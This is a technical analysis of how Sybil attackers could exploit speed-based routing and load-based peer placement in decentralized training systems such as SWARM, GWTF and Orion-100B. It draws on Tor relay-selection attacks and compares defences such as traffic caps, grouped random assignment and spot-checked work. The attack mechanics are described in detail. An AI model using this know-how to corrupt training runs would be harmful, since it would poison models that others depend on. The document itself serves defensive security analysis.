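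One peer can respond four times as fast as another because it has a better GPU, makes up its results, or is closer to the trainer. If processing a microbatch takes 50 milliseconds, a peer with a 10-millisecond round trip to the trainer responds in 60 milliseconds, and one with a 190-millisecond round trip responds in 240. Routing that favours fast peers therefore also favours nearby ones. Ryabinin and colleagues present this as an advantage because the routing adapts to the network by itself, but an attacker can exploit it by renting machines in the data centre where the trainers run.

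An honest fast peer slows down as its queue fills, which limits its share of the work, but a peer that makes up its results has no such limit.

The honest majority in Lemma 3.2 counts replicas, not traffic. Under SWARM's rule, two fast attackers among eight replicas supply most of the results that a trainer's running average learns from. If the replicas weight their gradients by the number of samples, the two also supply most of the stage's gradient. An attacker needs only a share 1/(1 + r) of a stage's replicas to handle half its traffic, which is one in five if r = 4. The same reasoning as in the lemma then gives

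d ≥ ln(p/ε) / (2(1/(1 + r) − f)²).

For 16 stages, a 1% risk and an attacker with 6.25% of the peers, the number of replicas required per stage rises from 20 to 196. In the 128-peer run, eight malicious identities capture a stage by number alone in only 0.7% of random assignments. If they respond four times as fast as honest peers, two in the same stage handle most of its traffic, and at least two share a stage in 85% of assignments.

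Newcomers may have a further advantage, because in the published pseudocode a new peer's total starts near zero, while the other peers' totals have been growing since the trainer started. If a trainer has sent 4,000 microbatches through a stage with eight equally fast replicas, each total equals 500 response times. Taken literally, the rule would then send about the next 510 microbatches to a newcomer before its total caught up. An attacker could leave and rejoin to get this burst again. A trainer can avoid the problem by starting newcomers at the stage's current lowest total.

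### Why load-based placement is predictable

SWARM also moves peers between stages. Every T seconds (300 in the main experiments), each peer writes the number of requests waiting in its queue to the shared table. The load of a stage is the sum of its peers' queue sizes. The peer with the shortest queue in the least loaded stage then moves to the most loaded stage and downloads that stage's weights. New peers also join the most loaded stage.

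An attacker can therefore read the table and join when its target stage is at the top. If it already has a peer at that stage, it does not need to wait, because peers report their own queues. One malicious peer at stage 6 can report an enormous queue, and the seven identities the attacker adds in the next five minutes will all go to stage 6. The attacker then has eight peers there, as many as the honest replicas.

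The rule can then help the attacker remove those honest replicas. If the malicious peers respond fast enough to take nearly all the traffic, the honest peers' queues empty. The malicious peers report queues that are short, but slightly longer than the honest ones. Stage 6 now looks the least loaded, so every five minutes the rule moves the peer with the shortest queue, which is an honest one, to another stage. Eight honest replicas would be gone in about 40 minutes.

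A newer system has a similar weakness. Blagoev, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Go With The Flow*, criticise SWARM for choosing each next peer greedily, without trying to minimise total training time. Their system, GWTF, estimates the cost of sending a microbatch from peer i to peer j as

(c<sub>i</sub> + c<sub>j</sub>)/2 + (λ<sub>ij</sub> + λ<sub>ji</sub>)/2 + 2 × size/(β<sub>ij</sub> + β<sub>ji</sub>),

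where c is computing time, λ is network delay and β is bandwidth. Peers then adjust their routes to reduce the largest costs. Blagoev and colleagues report up to 45% less training time in tests with mixed machines in 10 locations and many peers joining and leaving.

In GWTF, newcomers send their capacity to an elected leader, who periodically ranks them and assigns the one with the highest capacity to the busiest stage, the second-highest to the second-busiest, and so on. GWTF tolerates crashes but is not designed to handle dishonest peers, so an attacker could aim for a stage by choosing which capacity to report. Each microbatch also carries a list of the peers that have handled it, which is the information an attacker needs to direct suspicion at a particular honest peer.

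This kind of aiming is also possible in a design proposed for the anonymity network Tor. The design gives groups of users a shared set of entry relays and splits or rebuilds the sets as bandwidth changes. *Guard Sets in Tor using AS Relationships* shows that malicious relays could join many sets just by adjusting how much bandwidth they offered.

### How Tor's preference for fast relays failed

A path through Tor has three relays, and an attacker who controls the first and last can link the user to the website. Tor originally chose relays uniformly at random, but later favoured fast ones to balance the load. To identify fast relays, it relied on the bandwidth that relays claimed.

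Bauer, McCoy and colleagues (2007), in *Low-Resource Routing Attacks Against Tor*, tested how many paths malicious relays could compromise by overstating their bandwidth. They added six malicious relays to a private network of 60 honest ones, limited each malicious relay to 20 kilobytes per second, and had it advertise 1.5 megabytes per second. The six had 0.76% of the network's bandwidth but claimed about 36%. They compromised 6,291 of 13,568 paths, or 46%, compared with the 0.7% they would have compromised if relays had been chosen uniformly at random.

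False claims explain only part of this. If each end of a path has a 36% chance of being a malicious relay, the attacker has both ends in about 13% of cases. Bauer and colleagues also had their relays break any path on which they held only some of the positions they needed, forcing the user to build a new one. Honest relays also refused connections when full, while the malicious relays kept their small capacity free for new ones.

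A peer in SWARM would gain less from breaking paths, because the trainer replaces only the peer that failed and then avoids it for a few minutes. SWARM's trainers also rely on their own measurements, one of the remedies Bauer and colleagues suggest. Measurement works better in Tor, however, because a relay has to forward data to look fast, while a peer in a pipeline can make up its results.

Preferring nearby relays gave attackers a second opening. Wan, Johnson and colleagues (2019) studied three proposals that take location into account in *Guard Placement Attacks on Path Selection Algorithms for Tor*. One of them, LASTor, divides the map into cells, randomly picks one of the 20% of occupied cells closest to the user, and then picks a random relay in that cell. They calculated that an attacker with 0.216% of Tor's bandwidth could split it among 20 well-placed relays and become the entry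 point for 18% of users on average, 84 times its share under Tor's ordinary rule.

Another proposal, DeNASA, avoids relays whose traffic would pass through certain suspect networks. Users in one location had only one honest relay that met this condition. An attacker with two relays and the same small bandwidth could have attracted 54% of those users. A trainer with few nearby peers would be similarly exposed if it strongly preferred short connections.

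### The price of ignoring speed and distance

In the 2023 SWARM paper, Ryabinin and colleagues measured how delay affected the share of time GPUs spent computing. They ran pipeline stages on separate servers with 500 megabits per second of bandwidth. The table gives the results for layers of the size used in GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, and for a smaller model with compressed activations.

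| Added round-trip delay | GPT-3-size layers | Compressed model, three layers per stage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1% | 89.5% |
| 10 ms | 79.3% | 87.2% |
| 50 ms | 70.3% | 79.5% |
| 100 ms | 60.2% | 71.5% |
| 200 ms | 48.5% | 59.2% |

A delay of 100 milliseconds is roughly the delay between continents. Small layers slowed far more than larger ones, with GPU use falling from 18% to under 3% at that delay. As layers grow wider, computation grows faster than the data peers must send, so larger models lose less speed.

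This test used one trainer that waited for each result, but in a full SWARM run, each peer works through a queue of microbatches while others are in transit, which hides much of the delay. In a test with 16 workers, a delay of about 100 milliseconds increased processing time for GPT-3-size layers by 11% in SWARM and 33% in GPipe, a standard system with fixed pipelines. With smaller layers, the increases were 9% for SWARM and 171% for GPipe. An operator who sends microbatches to distant peers can therefore avoid most of the slowdown by keeping queues full, although queues take memory.

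Uniform routing, which ignores GPU speed, slows training more when the machines differ. A fleet of 400 T4s, an older and cheaper GPU, processed 17.6 training samples per second, and 56 A100s processed 16.9, so one A100 did the work of about seven T4s. Together, the two fleets processed 27.3. If the trainers had split the work evenly across all 456 machines, each A100 would have been limited to the speed of a T4, and the combined fleet would have processed about 20. By this estimate, uniform routing would have reduced the mixed fleet's speed by about a quarter.

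Leaving peers in place slows training as machines come and go, because the smallest stage limits the whole run. Ryabinin and colleagues simulated this with 32 hours of records from their own run, choosing at random which stage lost each departing peer. Without rebalancing, throughput was 82.7% of the best possible, compared with 95.8% when one peer could move every 300 seconds and 97.6% when one could move every 60 seconds. The gap grew over time, and in the last hour throughput was 45.4% of the best possible without rebalancing and 88.9% with rebalancing every 300 seconds.

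Assigning each newcomer to a random stage also leaves the stages unequal. If each of 128 peers draws one of 16 stages independently, the smallest stage gets about 3.6 peers on average instead of eight, which reduces throughput to about 45% of what equal stages would give. If the operator instead gives each stage eight places and assigns each newcomer a random vacant one, every stage ends up with eight peers.

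Stages with equal numbers of peers can still differ in capacity. Suppose that half of the 128 peers are twice as fast as the others. If the peers are shuffled randomly into stages of eight, the weakest stage gets about 1.7 fast peers on average, compared with four in a balanced run. Even if trainers weight the routing perfectly within each stage, the run reaches only about 80% of the balanced run's speed.

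### Placing peers by location

The largest reported penalty for random placement comes from Yuan, He and colleagues (2022), in *Decentralized Training of Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Environments*. They used 64 GPUs and simulated the connections between eight cities on three continents, with delays of up to 250 milliseconds and bandwidth as low as 0.3 gigabits per second. Their scheduler chooses which GPUs hold the same stage, which pass activations to each other, and the order of the groups in the pipeline. Training with it was up to 2.7 times as fast as with random placement. The whole system was 1.7 to 3.5 times slower than standard software in a data centre.

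The factor of 2.7 probably overstates the slowdown for a run like SWARM. The test used a fixed grid, so each microbatch had to cross whichever slow links the placement gave it. The model also had only 1.3 billion parameters, and at that size communication takes up most of the time. Yuan and colleagues found that the gap to the data centre shrank with bigger batches and deeper models. They also assumed that every device stays online and its connections remain stable.

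A scheduler like this would help a Sybil attacker, because it tries to place devices with fast connections to each other next to one another in the pipeline. An attacker's machines in one data centre have such connections, so the scheduler would tend to put those machines in consecutive stages of the same row. The attacker could strengthen the effect by delaying its messages to honest peers during the measurements.

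### Orion-100B in 2026

Macrocosmos' Orion-100B is a recent test of how much speed a pipeline can keep over ordinary internet connections. Its 16 stages had three replicas each, and each replica ran on a single A100 GPU in one of five data centres in the United States. Macrocosmos reports that the GPUs averaged 30.8% of their theoretical peak during training, which it estimates is about 65% of the speed of similar machines in one data centre. In the best six hours, when no machine left the run, the figures were 38% and 82%.

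These figures cover only the training phases, which took up 81.8% of the run. Between phases, the replicas uploaded and merged weights. Counting that time, the average speed was closer to 53% of a data centre's.

Compression did much to make this possible by shrinking the activations that pass between stages from 140.6 megabytes to 2.2. At the machines' median upload speed of 856 megabits per second, that cuts the transfer time from 1.3 seconds to 0.02. A peer's bandwidth then matters much less than it did in the 2022 and 2023 experiments. An operator loses less speed by ignoring bandwidth when choosing a path, but the delay caused by distance remains.

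Orion's routing algorithm chooses paths dynamically, as SWARM's does. Macrocosmos describes how many peers each stage had but doesn't say how it assigned peers to stages. It rented every machine, so it didn't need an unpredictable assignment. With only three peers per stage, the run would have been easy to attack. Under SWARM's rule, one malicious peer that responded four times as fast as the other two would have received two-thirds of its stage's traffic. If assignment had been random and 12 of the 48 machines had been malicious, the attacker would have had a 15% chance of holding at least two of the three replicas in a given stage.

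### Limiting what speed can earn

An operator can choose among several compromises between uniform routing and SWARM's rule. The table compares them for a stage of eight replicas, two of which are four times as fast as the other six. The middle columns assume that the two fast peers are malicious. The last column assumes that they are honest and gives the stage's speed as a percentage of its speed with every peer fully busy.

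| Routing rule | Attacker's traffic, 4 times as fast | Attacker's traffic, 10 times as fast | Stage speed if the fast peers are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 25% | 25% | 57% |
| No peer gets more than 1.5 times an equal share | 37.5% | 37.5% | 69% |
| Weight by the square root of speed | 40% | 51% | 71% |
| Draw two peers at random, use the faster | 46% | 46% | 80% |
| No peer gets more than twice an equal share | 50% | 50% | 86% |
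| Random choice among the four fastest | 50% | 50% | 29% |
| In proportion to speed (SWARM) | 57% | 77% | 100% |

Six of these rules lie on the same curve of speed against the fast peers' share of traffic. If the two fast peers take a share s and the six slow peers are always busy, the stage runs at 6/(1 − s) times the speed of one slow peer. No weighting can give honest fast machines more work without letting malicious ones get more too. Caps and random pairs limit an attacker's share however quickly it answers, while the square-root rule only slows the share's growth as the attacker gets faster.

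Choosing at random among the fastest few peers does badly on both speed and security. Here it leaves four peers idle, and the attacker can secure places on the short list. LASTor's random choice among nearby relays failed for a similar reason.

Tor researchers have tried versions of the other rules. In *A Tune up for Tor*, Snader replaced claimed bandwidth with measurements and let each user choose a balance between speed and anonymity. A trainer could choose a similar balance by setting the exponent on speed, where 0 gives uniform routing and 1 gives SWARM's rule.

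Wan and colleagues cap each relay's chance of selection at θ times its share of the network's total running cost. Their algorithm starts with the original rule's probabilities, cuts any above the cap down to it, and redistributes the excess among the other relays by the same rule until none is left. They prove that no placement strategy can then give an attacker more than θ times the share it pays for. For LASTor they recommend θ = 5, which increased the median expected distance to the chosen relay from 1,348 to 3,104 kilometres. It also improved the load balance, because attractive relays received fewer users. In *CLAPS*, Rochet, Wails and colleagues (2020) treat the choice of relays as an optimisation problem with a similar limit built in, and report that it comes close to the original goals of the location-based rules or exceeds them.

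Capping each peer's share of the work according to its hardware's running cost suits training better than capping all peers equally. An honest A100 costs more to run than a T4, so it could get more work, while an attacker with two cheap GPUs would stay near a 25% share however quickly it answered. The operator would have to verify which hardware each peer has.

### Random assignment within groups

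An operator can also keep the assignment random but restrict it to groups of similar or nearby peers. For example, it can shuffle fast and slow peers separately so that each stage gets four of each, which recovers the 20% lost to uneven capacity under a full shuffle. But if an attacker with 32 of the 128 identities makes them all fast, at twice the speed of a slow peer, it handles at least half of a given stage's traffic in 31% of assignments, compared with 20% under a full shuffle.

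Grouping peers by location saves more time but is riskier. Suppose the 128 peers come from four regions with 32 peers each, and each region serves four consecutive stages. A microbatch crosses between regions three times in the forward pass, instead of about 11 times under a full shuffle. However, an attacker can choose where it rents machines. If it places all eight of its identities in one region, it holds at least half of one of the four stages there in 33% of random draws. With a full shuffle, it holds at least half of a stage in 0.7% of draws.

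It is safer to give each region a complete pipeline, with two replicas of every stage, and to average the weights across all four regions. An attacker with eight identities in one region can then never hold four of a stage's eight replicas. But if microbatches stay within their region, there is a 69% chance that the attacker owns both local replicas of some stage and so handles every microbatch in that region, a quarter of the run's data.

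A similar compromise for newcomers is to assign each one at random to one of the few stages with the highest load. If the operator draws from the four most loaded stages, an attacker needs about four joins for each place in its target stage, as long as that stage remains among the four. SWARM's rule requires one join, and a uniform draw requires 16. The operator has to measure the load itself, because otherwise one false report can keep the target stage among the four.

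### Counting only checked work

Speed weights would be safer if peers could earn them only with verified results. Suppose every peer starts with an equal share of the traffic, trusted machines recompute a random 2% of results, and a peer's speed counts only once it has passed ten checks. In the 128-peer run, where each replica handles 16 microbatches per update at first, an honest peer needs about 31 updates to pass ten checks. A peer that makes up all its results fails its first check after about 50 microbatches, or three updates. One that skips half of its work has about one chance in a thousand of passing ten checks.

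Random checks are too slow to protect training by themselves. Dolatabadi and colleagues note that some attacks do serious damage within a few steps, so the operator still needs a check on every result. But a check such as SENTINEL can't replace the recomputation, because a peer could pass it by returning the running average.

This adds about 2% more computation and requires at least one trusted machine in each stage to hold its weights. An attacker can then no longer increase its traffic by inventing results, and has to buy fast GPUs or rent machines close to the trainers. Subtracting each peer's network delay from its response time would not reliably remove the advantage of being nearby, because a peer can make its GPU look faster than it is by answering test messages slowly and real work quickly. A cap on traffic avoids this problem because it does not depend on timing.
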